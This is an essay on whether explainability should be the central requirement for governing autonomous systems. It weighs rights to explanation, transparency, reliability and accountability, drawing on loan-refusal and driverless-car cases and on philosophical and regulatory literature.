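# Should explainability remain the central requirement for governing autonomous systems?

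## What explainability is and what it would mean for it to be central

A system is explainable if someone can explain its outputs to a given audience for a given purpose. Many ethics codes, and some laws, now require explainability of autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that select decisions or actions without a person approving each one. The rationale is that people who can find out why a machine did what it did can catch its mistakes, object to its injustices and hold its owners accountable. Critics doubt that explanations achieve this. They would rather base governance on proven reliability (how regularly a system gives correct results under the conditions in which people use it) and on institutions that must answer for what they deploy. Much of the disagreement depends on what each side means by an explanation, and on what it means for explainability to be "central".

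### Two cases

A woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. A program scores her application and refuses it within seconds, and no employee looks at it. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. When she asks why, she may want to know which facts counted against her, or what she would have to change to get the loan next year. She may also be asking a different kind of question, whether the bank should have counted those facts at all.

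The other case is the "Molly problem", devised by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and discussed in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021). A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an empty driverless car hits her, and there are no witnesses. Explaining why the car hit her means establishing what happened over a second or two: whether the sensors registered her, whether the software took her for a pedestrian, where it predicted she would walk, and why it held its speed. Driving software divides into perception, localisation, planning and control, and the fault may lie in any of these or in how they fit together. It may also lie with whoever approved the software for that road or cut short a round of tests. A full explanation then has to cover the sociotechnical system, which is the machine together with the people,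 organisations and rules through which it has its effects.

The cases differ in what an explanation can achieve and who asks for it. A bank can reverse a refusal, so an explanation may help the applicant get a wrong decision corrected. A collision cannot be undone, so the value of an explanation lies in settling who must answer for the harm and in preventing the next collision. The applicant asks on her own behalf, whereas investigators, insurers and the family ask after a collision.

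### Why a trained network is opaque

A bank can score loan applicants with a formula that adds points for income and subtracts points for debts, and refuse anyone who scores below a threshold. Anyone who can add can follow the formula, and the person who wrote it chose every number. A neural network consists of many more sums of a similar kind, but nobody chooses the numbers. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Often this function replaces negative totals with zero, so the unit's output is max(0, w·x + b), where x stands for the inputs, w for the weights and b for the constant. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. A very small network for loans, with 20 facts about the applicant as inputs, two layers of 100 units and a single output, has 12,301 adjustable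 numbers, called parameters.

Engineers choose the layers, the training data and the measure of error. The training procedure starts from random parameters, compares the network's outputs with the known outcomes of past loans, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Jessica Newman wrote in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* that developers typically do not determine the value of specific parameters or how the model reaches an answer. The bank's engineers can therefore explain that the network has its parameters because those values reduced the error on past loans, but they may still be unable to explain why it turned down this applicant.

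An auditor with the code and all 12,301 numbers could recompute the refusal by hand and still could not say why the application was refused, because a late payment affects the result through a hundred units, and its effect at each one depends on everything else in the application. The same late payment might lead to one applicant's refusal and barely affect another's result. The car's software is even harder to follow because its inputs include camera pixels, none of which means anything on its own. From here on, an opaque system means one whose individual outputs people cannot explain even with full access to its code and parameters.

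MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, applied rules that people had written, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. But Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, observe that early systems of this sort fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Someone has to select the parts that answer the question and put them in terms the questioner can use.

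### Explainability and its neighbours

Explainability has no agreed definition. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on AI in finance, collects several definitions from regulators and international bodies. American agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". One of these agencies, the banking regulator OCC, adds that bank personnel should reasonably understand the process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) says the people affected should be able to understand how the system arrived at its outcome, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far one can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The definitions differ mostly in who has to understand the system. A loan model might meet the OCC's definition because the bank's risk department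 understands it well enough, but fail the OECD's because the applicant does not.

This is why the definition includes an audience and a purpose. *Explainability Is Not a Feature*, a position paper on trustworthy AI, argues that explainability is a relational requirement that depends on people's roles, the decision at hand and the risks, and that it is a mistake to describe it as a technical property of the model. The question "is this model explainable?" cannot be answered without specifying to whom and for what purpose. Newman reports interviews from 2020 with roughly thirty people at organisations that had adopted explanation methods. Most of the organisations used the methods as "sanity checks" for their own engineers and found it difficult to offer explanations to end users. Such an organisation could truthfully call its system explainable even if its customers received no explanation.

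Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation as information, presented intelligibly, that gives a reason or part of a reason for an outcome. A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output. Many explanations of neural networks are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method or the system itself generates them after the output. These explanations may not be faithful, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy and instability among the weaknesses of existing methods.

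Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system. A bank is transparent if it publishes that a program makes its loan decisions, which data the program uses and how often it errs. The bank can publish all of this even if the program is opaque. Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems* gives a similar definition from a technical standard, under which a system is transparent if the relevant people can get appropriate information about it, including its limitations and design choices. A recorder that stores a car's sensor readings, speed and braking also makes the car more transparent. Omeiza and colleagues want the explanation in Molly's case to contain the vehicle's observations and the road rules and signs on which it acted, and much of that is record-keeping. Investigators could learn from such records that the brakes came on late, even if no one could explain why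 the network interpreted the scene as it did.

A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow, as the points formula is and the network is not. Usage varies here too. IBM reserves "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings, as opposed to giving reasons for its output. Omeiza and colleagues apply it to techniques that are clear enough for their intended audience, mostly developers, and do not expect laypeople to understand an interpretable model quickly. A refused applicant who receives two hundred lines of scoring rules still needs someone to tell her which lines decided her case.

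A justification gives reasons why a decision or policy is right, whatever mechanism produced it. A decision can have an explanation without a justification, or the reverse. In 2020, students in England received exam grades from an algorithm that gave weight to their schools' past results and so favoured rich schools. Newman cites the case because the algorithm was simple, and people protested because they could see how it worked. The bank's refusal might be the opposite case, a sound decision that nobody can explain, since the applicant really could not have repaid. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, includes both ideas under transparency, which it says covers knowing how and why a model behaved as it did and being able to justify the design process and the outcome. Combining them is convenient for a list of principles, but it obscures the fact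 that an applicant who demands reasons may want a justification. Evidence that the bank's criteria are lawful and predict repayment might satisfy her where a list of influential variables would not.

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must answer to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Someone has responsibility for an outcome when others can properly attribute it to them, for credit or blame. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Trust is a person's expectation, under uncertainty and at some risk, that another person or a machine will help achieve a goal. It differs from trustworthiness, which refers to the qualities that make such reliance right.

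### How explanation became a leading demand

The American military did much to popularise the phrase "explainable AI". DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, formulated an explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Eleven teams built explainable systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The agency had in mind intelligence analysts who received recommendations from software that often raised false alarms, and operators who had to decide which missions to give to an autonomous vehicle. Gunning and Aha list the questions such users would ask the machine, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

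DARPA's definition of explainable AI accordingly covered more than explanation. A system should be able to explain its rationale, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Thorough test results might supply much of the information about strengths and future behaviour, even for an opaque system. The definition was also written for the system's user, and neither the loan applicant nor Molly was a user. Ethics codes later extended the demand to people who have no choice about relying on the machine and may want to contest what it did.

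Many later codes echo the principle of explicability, which *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) proposed. The paper reports the work of a European committee that compared six existing sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all. Four headings from medical ethics covered most of them: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The committee argued that a fifth was needed, explicability, which combines intelligibility, as an answer to "how does it work?", with accountability, as an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?" The committee worried that people might come to regard some systems as beyond understanding and hence beyond control, and its examples included autonomous vehicles that had caused deaths and automated judgements of creditworthiness.

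The committee gave explicability a special position because the other principles depend on it. To know whether an AI system does good or harm, people must understand the good or harm it is doing. To decide sensibly what to delegate, they must know how the system would act in their place. To do justice after a bad outcome, they must hold someone accountable, which requires some understanding of why the outcome arose. This is the strongest early argument for putting explanation at the centre, but only the last step clearly requires explaining why a particular result came about, and that explanation might concern a skipped test rather than a network's parameters. For the other steps, statistics on refusals and defaults could reveal the harm a loan program does, and trials could show how a car tends to act, without anyone explaining a single output. Because explicability includes accountability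 by definition, readers can easily take an argument for accountability as an argument for intelligibility. Besides explanation, the committee recommended audits, an ombudsperson, a process of redress, compulsory insurance for some classes of system and a European oversight agency.

The idea entered European policy within months. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published draft guidelines in December 2018 and, after receiving more than 500 comments, the final text in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The group's four ethical principles were respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

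Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 documents with ethical principles for AI, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. Transparency was the most frequent principle, appearing in 73 documents, ahead of justice and fairness in 68 and responsibility in 60. The transparency category covered explainability, interpretability, disclosure and "communication", so the figure does not prove a consensus on explainability. A company's promise to tell customers how it uses their data could have counted. Jobin and colleagues also found that the proposed disclosures varied widely, from source code to investments. Proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector, and proposals for audits mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations. A count of mentions also cannot show how much weight the drafters would give a principle when it conflicts with another.

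The demand for explainability continues. In January 2026, the Ontario Human Rights Commission and the province's privacy commissioner jointly issued *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which apply to public bodies. Under these principles, AI systems "must be explainable", and an institution must be able to describe how and why a system produced an output, in more or less detail depending on the audience. Explainability is part of the transparency principle, which the commissioners consider equal in importance to the principles on validity and reliability, safety, privacy, human rights and accountability.

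### Four claims in one phrase

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, advises organisations in *Policies and procedures* to embed explainability "as a core requirement of your use of AI". Calling explainability a core requirement can mean at least four things. It could mean that explainability is necessary, so nobody may deploy an autonomous system whose outputs are not explainable. It could mean that explainability is sufficient, so being explainable is enough to make a system well governed. It could mean that explainability takes priority over accuracy, privacy or cost when they conflict. Or it could mean that explainability is the default, which deployers must provide unless they can show good reason not to.

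The claims are logically distinct. Necessity excludes opaque systems but doesn't help choose between two systems that both meet the requirement. Priority settles that choice, but not whether to use an opaque system when the only alternative is no system at all. The default claim allows exceptions, so it contradicts necessity. Someone can hold any of these three claims and reject sufficiency.

To show that explainability is necessary, its defenders would have to identify something that only explanation can secure. Explanations might fulfill a duty to give reasons, which the bank owes the applicant however accurate its program is, or reveal a class of faults that testing misses. A single field in which opaque systems work well and their opacity wrongs nobody would be enough to refute the claim that all systems must be explainable. Defenders can respond by limiting the requirement to sufficiently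 serious decisions, or to decisions about people, but the bank's program and the car may then need different treatment. The applicant arguably has a complaint even if the program never errs, since someone has made a decision about her affairs without telling her why, but it is hard to see who could complain of opacity in a car that never hit anyone. Requiring explainability also has a drawback in finance. According to CDBF, a Swiss banking-law publication drawing on the paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, strict application of the current rules in effect prohibits the most advanced models, and with them possibly better tools for managing risk.

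Few published works argue that explainability is sufficient. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) quotes the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, as saying that transparency and explainability may be "only the first step in creating trustworthy systems", and Newman argues that users should not have to judge whether a system's process is adequate or force changes when it is not. The English exam grades are a clear counterexample to sufficiency. Evidence that faults, once explained, tend to disappear without auditors, courts or regulators could support the claim, but this would happen only if the people who receive the explanations had the power to act on them. The claim deserves attention mainly because organisations can act on it without stating it, as a bank does when it sends each refused applicant a list of four factors and then closes the file.

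Whether explainability should have priority depends first on whether it conflicts with other aims. Gunning and Aha describe an inherent tension between performance and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate and opaque end and decision trees at the other. Their graph of this tension, which they call "notional", is an illustration that isn't based on measurements. If a points formula predicts repayment as well as a network does, the bank can use the formula without losing accuracy. Where there is a real gap, it matters how large it is and whom it harms. Suppose an interpretable vision system failed to detect one pedestrian in ten thousand and an opaque one failed to detect one in a hundred thousand. Giving explainability priority would then mean accepting ten times as many missed pedestrians, which few people would do. A slightly less accurate loan model means some more bad loans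 and mistaken refusals, which a society might tolerate in order to give everyone reasons. Newman notes other conflicts, since explanations can leak information about the people in the training data and help competitors copy a model. The Ontario document rejects priority for explainability by ranking its principles equally, but this leaves a hospital or ministry without a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

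The default claim comes closest to what several public bodies now ask. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* calls for information about the factors and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". More specific guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, says insurers should explain outcomes meaningfully, especially where these affect consumers or solvency. Insurers could use a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. If a highly complex system cannot be explained to the desired level, the insurer should adopt and document other measures, such as guardrails and human oversight. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also discuss the models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. They suggest that regulators might allow complex models only for certain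 categories of risk, or set a floor under the results. In all these cases, the deployer bears the burden of proof.

A default of this kind is defensible if substitutes exist that serve the purpose of the explanation, and if someone other than the deployer can check that they do. Which substitutes are adequate depends on that purpose. If the applicant needs an explanation in order to contest the refusal, figures on the model's overall accuracy are no substitute, though a new decision by a loan officer with authority to overrule the program might be. If the aim after Molly's accident is to prevent another, crash records and demanding tests might achieve it. Those who think explanation is necessary will object that some people are owed one and that nothing else can meet that obligation. A practical objection is that a default protects people only as long as regulators sometimes refuse exceptions.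 If every bank can get an exception by reporting that its opaque model is more accurate, the requirement only adds paperwork.

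## Whether people are owed reasons for automated decisions

Moral philosophers who think people have a right to reasons make the most ambitious case for treating explainability as a necessary condition. On their view, a bank that refuses a loan and cannot tell the applicant why has wronged her, even if the refusal was correct. Vredenburgh (2022) argues in detail for such a right in *The Right to Explanation*, starting with two cases.

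In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. wakes on his thirtieth birthday to find police officers standing over him. Nobody tells him the charge or the rules of the court, and the authorities execute him on the eve of his thirty-first birthday. In a real case, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify poor teachers, and used its scores in deciding whom to fire. Only eight per cent of the city's eighth graders were performing at grade level in mathematics. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how officials could defend judging teachers by a score that they could not explain.

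Josef K. belongs in the argument, although his court has no computers, because his complaint resembles the teachers'. An institution made a momentous decision about him and kept him ignorant of the rules. The right Vredenburgh defends therefore covers paper bureaucracies as well as programs, so it does not hold machines to a higher standard than people.

### The interest in self-advocacy

The argument has five steps:

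1. People have a right to something when a duty to provide it would protect a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, would protect it better than the alternatives, and would come at a tolerable cost.
2. People subject to hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid have such an interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to fit their conduct to the rules.
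3. Opacity threatens this ability.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Decision-makers can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.

The account of rights comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats rights as limits on the discretion of individuals and institutions. On this approach, a burden is acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it. The bank and its other customers are also affected, so the applicant's interest has to be weighed against theirs.

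Informed self-advocacy consists of three abilities, which Vredenburgh calls representation (having one's interests heard when others make the rules), agency (learning the rules and planning around them) and accountability (getting mistakes and unfairness put right). Josef K. has none of them. The abilities depend on one another, since it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a post unless one can expect to have errors corrected along the way.

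These abilities matter in hierarchies because those higher up can impose duties on others and punish failure, while knowledge of the rules is scattered across the organisation. People have a right to them only in hierarchies they cannot reasonably avoid. A state that can jail people is the obvious case, but private institutions also qualify if they distribute goods that people need for a fair chance in life. The woman can hardly avoid banks if she needs credit to buy a home or pay for a degree, even though nobody forces her to apply for a loan.

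Some decisions fall outside the right because little depends on them, and others because they need no explaining. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver whom a camera has filmed passing a red light. Demanding a full explanation of the ticket would be unreasonable, and a simple description of the event is enough. The driver knows the rule and can see the evidence, and so can already contest the ticket or stop at red lights in future.

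### The explanations that decision-makers owe

An explanation of a refusal might give the motives of whoever refused, the causes of the refusal, or the reasons in favour of it. Vredenburgh argues that people have a claim to causal explanations and to normative ones (those that give the reasons in favour), both framed in terms of the relevant rule. She reaches this conclusion by asking what information each ability requires.

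People who want a say in a rule need to know what it is and why its makers think it is justified. When the American communications regulator consulted the public in 2017 on repealing net neutrality, most people would not have known what to consider if it had asked only whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally. A notice that states the proposed rule and the main reasons for it gives people somewhere to start. It also helps someone challenge a decision, because she can check whether the reasons apply to her.

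To plan, people need causal information about which factors count in their favour and what they generally have to do to satisfy the rule. A lender might disclose that it looks at debt relative to income and explain what tends to lower that ratio. These are generalisations about borrowers and repayment, not descriptions of how the model processed one application. Vredenburgh sees a further advantage in providing this information, since people who know the real causes of repayment have less reason to manipulate whatever proxy for it the program measures.

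Her normative explanation therefore differs from what engineers usually mean by explaining a model. It is close to a justification of the rule, which the bank could partly give without being able to trace a single refusal through its network. An Australian program that sent debt notices to welfare recipients shows how useful such general information can be. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year, so it overestimated what seasonal workers had earned in their lean periods. Once campaigners publicised the method, recipients could correct their notices without learning how the program had handled their own files.

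The cost condition creates a dilemma, because a simple explanation may leave out what the applicant needs, while a complete one may be too hard to understand for anyone who can't afford an expert. Tailoring an explanation to each person would solve this but would burden decision-makers too heavily. Vredenburgh instead proposes that decision-makers supply high-level descriptions of their rules and that free experts and advocates help people use them. She points to Indiana, where a pilot programme automated decisions on welfare eligibility. Claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which paper or signature was missing. Experts who see many cases can also notice patterns of unfairness that can't be seen in a single case.

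High-level rules may still misdescribe a very complex model, and a bank could exploit that to give applicants an illusion of understanding. Vredenburgh accepts this danger and argues that the explanation required depends on the stakes. If a decision imposes serious harms or withholds entitlements, the right to explanation rules out procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to conform to them. If it distributes benefits, such as jobs, more abstract explanations may be enough, provided that rival candidates are equally well placed to use them. She describes the right as part of a package because an explanation is useless without a procedure for appeal.

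### Autonomy and the perfect hiring program

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, uses a hypothetical case to argue that self-advocacy matters for more than catching errors, so even a very good program would not make it redundant. In this case, a program called GOV-1 assesses all applicants for government jobs using a questionnaire. Careful analysis has established that no human team or rival program picks better candidates. GOV-1 is unbiased, and people trust it. Rejected candidates can have another system reconsider them, and the government takes responsibility for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government career cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or a place on an international exchange, or whether she was wrong to give up her role in the student union for an extra mathematics course.

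On Vaassen's account, the student has lost some of her autonomy, the ability to shape her life according to her own goals. An appeal does not restore it, because she needed the information years before she applied. The case is a good counterexample to the idea that reliability, fairness and accountability are all people could want from a decision procedure. It is less clear that the case establishes a right, because once the criteria are public, candidates will train for the questionnaire and GOV-1 may stop picking the best of them. The student's interest in planning then competes with everyone else's interest in having capable officials.

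A modest kind of causal explanation would help the applicant. In this sense, a factor explains an outcome if changing it, with the other causes held fixed, goes along with a change in the outcome or its probability. The bank could test this by rerunning the refused loan application with the late payment deleted and everything else unchanged. If the score now clears the threshold, the late payment helps explain the refusal. The bank can learn this without interpreting the network's 12,301 parameters, and a list of which units had fired, though accurate, would not help the applicant.

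Vaassen adds that only robust patterns, which hold for most applicants in most circumstances, are worth reporting. Such patterns are harder to find in a network that treats the same late payment differently from one file to the next, and whether probing from outside reliably yields correct explanations is an empirical question. The smallest change that would change the decision also differs between applicants. Some would find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postcode, so applicants need several options.

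Banks and software developers already have formats for such information. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) groups two of them together as "feature-highlighting explanations". These are the counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have had to differ for the decision to go her way, and the statement of "principal reasons" that American credit law requires after a refusal.

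In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that counterfactual explanations can leave people less free. Suppose a child protection program told parents what they must change to keep their child: stop drinking, start psychiatric treatment, move house. The parents would know how to keep their child, but they could not judge whether the instructions made sense and would have to take them on authority. Whoever chose which counterfactuals to report would gain power over how the parents live. Giving them more such instructions would not help much. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system to the public, by standards that citizens have settled politically.

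### What those who govern owe the public

That proposal draws on the argument in Lazar (2022), *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, that explanations are owed mainly to the political community, of which the decision subject is one member. The argument starts from power. A company whose risk score informs bail decisions across many jurisdictions can alter all of them by telling its engineers to adopt a different measure of fairness. Previously, no individual could do that without going through legislatures or courts. Such power is in tension with individual liberty, equality between citizens and a people's control over its own affairs, even when its holders do good.

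To relieve the tension, the powerful must follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise power. Lazar calls these conditions procedural legitimacy and proper authority, and argues that neither can exist in secret. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick a hundred litter constables at random, notifies only those chosen, and keeps no record. A constable then orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. She cannot verify that he is a constable, so it is doubtful that his order gives her any reason to obey. The town failed to give him authority because it tried to do so in secret. Lazar's publicity requirement is that reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with authority. He concludes that the powerful must be able to explain their decisions.

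He says this requires that citizens know which rules a system applied, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and who authorised whom to build and use it. He explicitly does not require technical explanations of how inscrutable models work. Much of this is transparency as defined earlier, which a government could provide even if nobody could explain the program's individual outputs. Testing whether the model is stable and relies on the right factors does require studying its behaviour. Even so, officials need only be able to give an explanation on demand, and it may concern the system as a whole. If publishing it would help people game the system, they may give it to elected representatives in private. A government could do all this and still give the refused applicant no reasons. Her claim to an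 explanation has to come from an argument such as Vredenburgh's or Vaassen's.

A critic may reply that good results are what count, as when a patient prefers a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has features that government often lacks: trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Bail decisions lack all three. For example, if a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and the judge detains him, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. Lazar's answer is persuasive for bail, but it leaves a weaker duty to give reasons wherever results can be measured and the decision-maker wants the same outcome as the person affected.

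### Whether something else would do as well

Vredenburgh argues that explanations are necessary if they protect self-advocacy better than the alternatives. She tests this on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test in the application. No employer gave reasons, but this was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one, so she needs to hear the employer's reason before she can challenge it.

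This shows that reasons are more useful to an individual than bare evidence, but not that they are more useful than an institution acting for her. A regulator that examined every hiring test each year, and sued employers whose tests screened out people with psychiatric diagnoses, might help people in Behm's position more than a letter that each of them must understand and act on alone.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a right to an explanation is in most cases superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what its defenders care about. They distinguish a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right derived from public reason (the idea that those in power must justify its use in terms citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They also see no good reason to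 demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar matters in social and natural science policy.

The complaint about singling out automation does not apply to Vredenburgh, whose right to explanation covers any institution of the relevant kind. To the objection that there are better alternatives to explanation, she can reply that regulators also need reasons. Under American discrimination law, for example, when statistics reveal a suspicious pattern, the employer must justify the practice. An explanation is still necessary, but an official demands it, and only when there is evidence of unfairness. Accepting this arrangement for hiring is a real concession to the critics. The arrangement is less attractive for welfare or credit, where one wrong decision can do serious damage and may not be part of any pattern.

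Karlan and Kugelberg grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified individual decision, but they judge such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. But rights often protect people against rare events. A defence lawyer changes the verdict in only some trials, and every defendant has a claim to one because nobody can tell beforehand which trials those are. It is also hard to establish that the cases Karlan and Kugelberg describe are rare while most refusals come without reasons. The comparison with criminal trials does make the cost condition harder to meet, however, since a refused loan is usually much less serious than a prison sentence and justifies less expense.

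*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) describes a different substitute, which is to judge automated decisions by what they do. A system that consistently favours the rich or promotes racist judicial policies can be condemned without anyone discovering why it does so. This method is often better for judging unfairness between groups, because a disparity shows up only across many cases.

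Focusing on outcomes does little for any one person. Suppose an audit finds that the bank's program refuses 2% of the applicants who would have repaid, and that the rate is the same for every group. The bank may have good reason to be pleased, but a woman who was wrongly refused still has no grounds to get her refusal reversed. Even that rate is hard to measure, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The student planning her life around GOV-1 already has excellent outcome statistics, and they don't help her. Taylor acknowledges that it remains unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve autonomy and the other aims.

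### Whether anyone can supply the reasons

Taylor prefers outcomes partly because she doubts that satisfactory explanations are available. She finds "meaningful information", the phrase in European data protection law, too broad to be very useful, since even being told that an opaque program made the decision is meaningful information of a sort. She thinks one can at least partly explain a decision by identifying, at the level of detail the person needs, a factor without which it would have gone differently. This is feasible for simple systems, but whether it can be done for complex ones is an open question. An explanation that exists in principle doesn't help an applicant if nobody can give it to her.

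Someone refused a loan often needs to know more than which factor counted against her. A bank might hold a short loan history against her because it is evidence of how responsibly she will borrow, or merely because people with long histories tend to be wealthier. She has to know which reason applied to judge whether the refusal was fair. But Taylor thinks it is confused to ask a program for reasons, like asking a cloud why it rained.

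Rerunning applications with altered inputs, as Vaassen suggests, may recover many of the factors behind a decision. The applicant can ask the bank for the reasons. People at the bank chose to predict repayment, chose the data and set the threshold, and a normative explanation, in Vredenburgh's sense, gives their reasons for those choices. Taylor objects that companies usually keep such reasons hidden, but a duty to explain would forbid that secrecy, so it can hardly count against the duty.

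The case is more awkward when the network has found a pattern by itself and the bank relies on it only because it predicts repayment. The bank can still tell the applicant this, so that she at least knows what she is arguing against. Most people would probably accept it as a reason for considering missed payments, but many would reject it as a reason for considering a postcode.

Taylor's remaining worry is that the right would subject banks, hospitals and police forces to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries or bank managers. She treats this as a reason to require a stronger argument for the right, not as an objection in itself. Defenders can answer that some employers already face such scrutiny. Under British guidance on workplace discipline, which Vredenburgh cites, employers should have clear rules and record their reasons for any action.

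### The price in accuracy

An explanation that serves self-advocacy has to be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth about the decision, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, object that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the criteria for a good choice rather than set them in advance.

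The reasons for a decision about a tax exemption are easy to state, because the law lists the conditions. They are harder to state when a committee chooses the director of a new research institute. Experienced members may recognise the best candidate without being able to explain fully why. If they must give reasons that a rejected candidate can verify, they will tend to rely on things that are easy to check, such as publication counts, and will probably choose worse. Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off in human decisions and one with a similar structure in AI systems. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself justify a general right to explanation, because requiring "thick" explanations would systematically make decisions worse.

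Vredenburgh's partial answer is to let the institution decide by its complex method and explain itself in simpler rules, so accuracy need not suffer. But a simple rule may not match what the complex method did, and then it fails the test of reliability. Her distinction between harms and benefits is a better answer. She already accepts abstract explanations in many competitions for jobs, where criteria that nobody can write down beforehand are most likely. She is strictest about decisions such as punishment and welfare, where rules usually exist in advance.

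It also matters how much requiring an explanation reduces accuracy, and who is harmed as a result. A right to reasons can be justified even if it makes decisions somewhat less accurate. Courts exclude certain kinds of evidence, knowing that some verdicts will be less accurate, because they value a fair procedure. Similarly, showing that some accuracy is lost does not settle whether a lender should accept a few more defaults in order to give applicants reasons.

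Cordasco and Véliz accept that institutions sometimes owe thick explanations, but they derive this duty from legality, fairness and trust. Kim and Routledge (2021) had already used trust to defend a right to explanation from businesses in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. In practice, basing the duty on these grounds narrows it. A welfare office would owe reasons because the law binds it to certain criteria, while a company filling an unusual post might owe candidates only an assurance that the process was fair.

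### A duty of consideration

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that those who make high-stakes decisions about people owe them duties of consideration, some epistemic and some practical. On this view, the wrong lies in how the decision-maker treats the person, and the question of what to tell her comes second. Automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate these duties, which is a weighty reason against using opaque systems.

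A right to be considered differs from a right to explanation. A loan officer might study an application carefully, weigh what refusal would mean for the applicant, decide against her and never write to her. He has considered her case without giving her an explanation. Suppose instead that a program marks her down for a late payment that fell in a week when she was in hospital, and the bank sends her a letter naming the late payment. That explanation is accurate, but nobody has considered whether the late payment meant anything in her case.

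The duty also avoids much of the problem of intelligibility, because the person who has to understand the grounds for the decision is the one who makes it. A bank that doesn't know what its network is responding to can hardly be sure that it has taken the right facts into account, so opacity is a problem even for an applicant who doesn't want to hear reasons. Cordasco and Véliz's objection is also weaker here, since committee members can consider a candidate properly even if they can't express their judgement in a form that can be checked.

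It is less certain that opacity causes the harm. A bank that applies a transparent points formula to a hundred thousand online applications gives none of them individual thought. If the bank fulfilled its duty to consider applicants when it designed the formula, by choosing relevant facts and setting a fair threshold, it might also fulfill that duty when it uses a network, by testing the network thoroughly on many kinds of people. A defender of explainability could reply that tests show only that the network is usually right, not that it responds to the facts that matter about this person. This returns to the question of how far evidence of reliability can replace understanding. And since applicants cannot see whether anyone considered them, enforcing the duty would require records and reviews, and often explanations too.

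### From the applicant to the pedestrian

In the case of Molly, the girl whom a driverless car hits as she crosses the road, the car's software estimated what was in front of it and selected a speed. She had not applied for anything, and no institution had decided her case under a rule. An account of how the network processed the camera image would not have helped her plan or contest anything in the seconds before the collision. The argument from self-advocacy therefore does not entitle her to that account.

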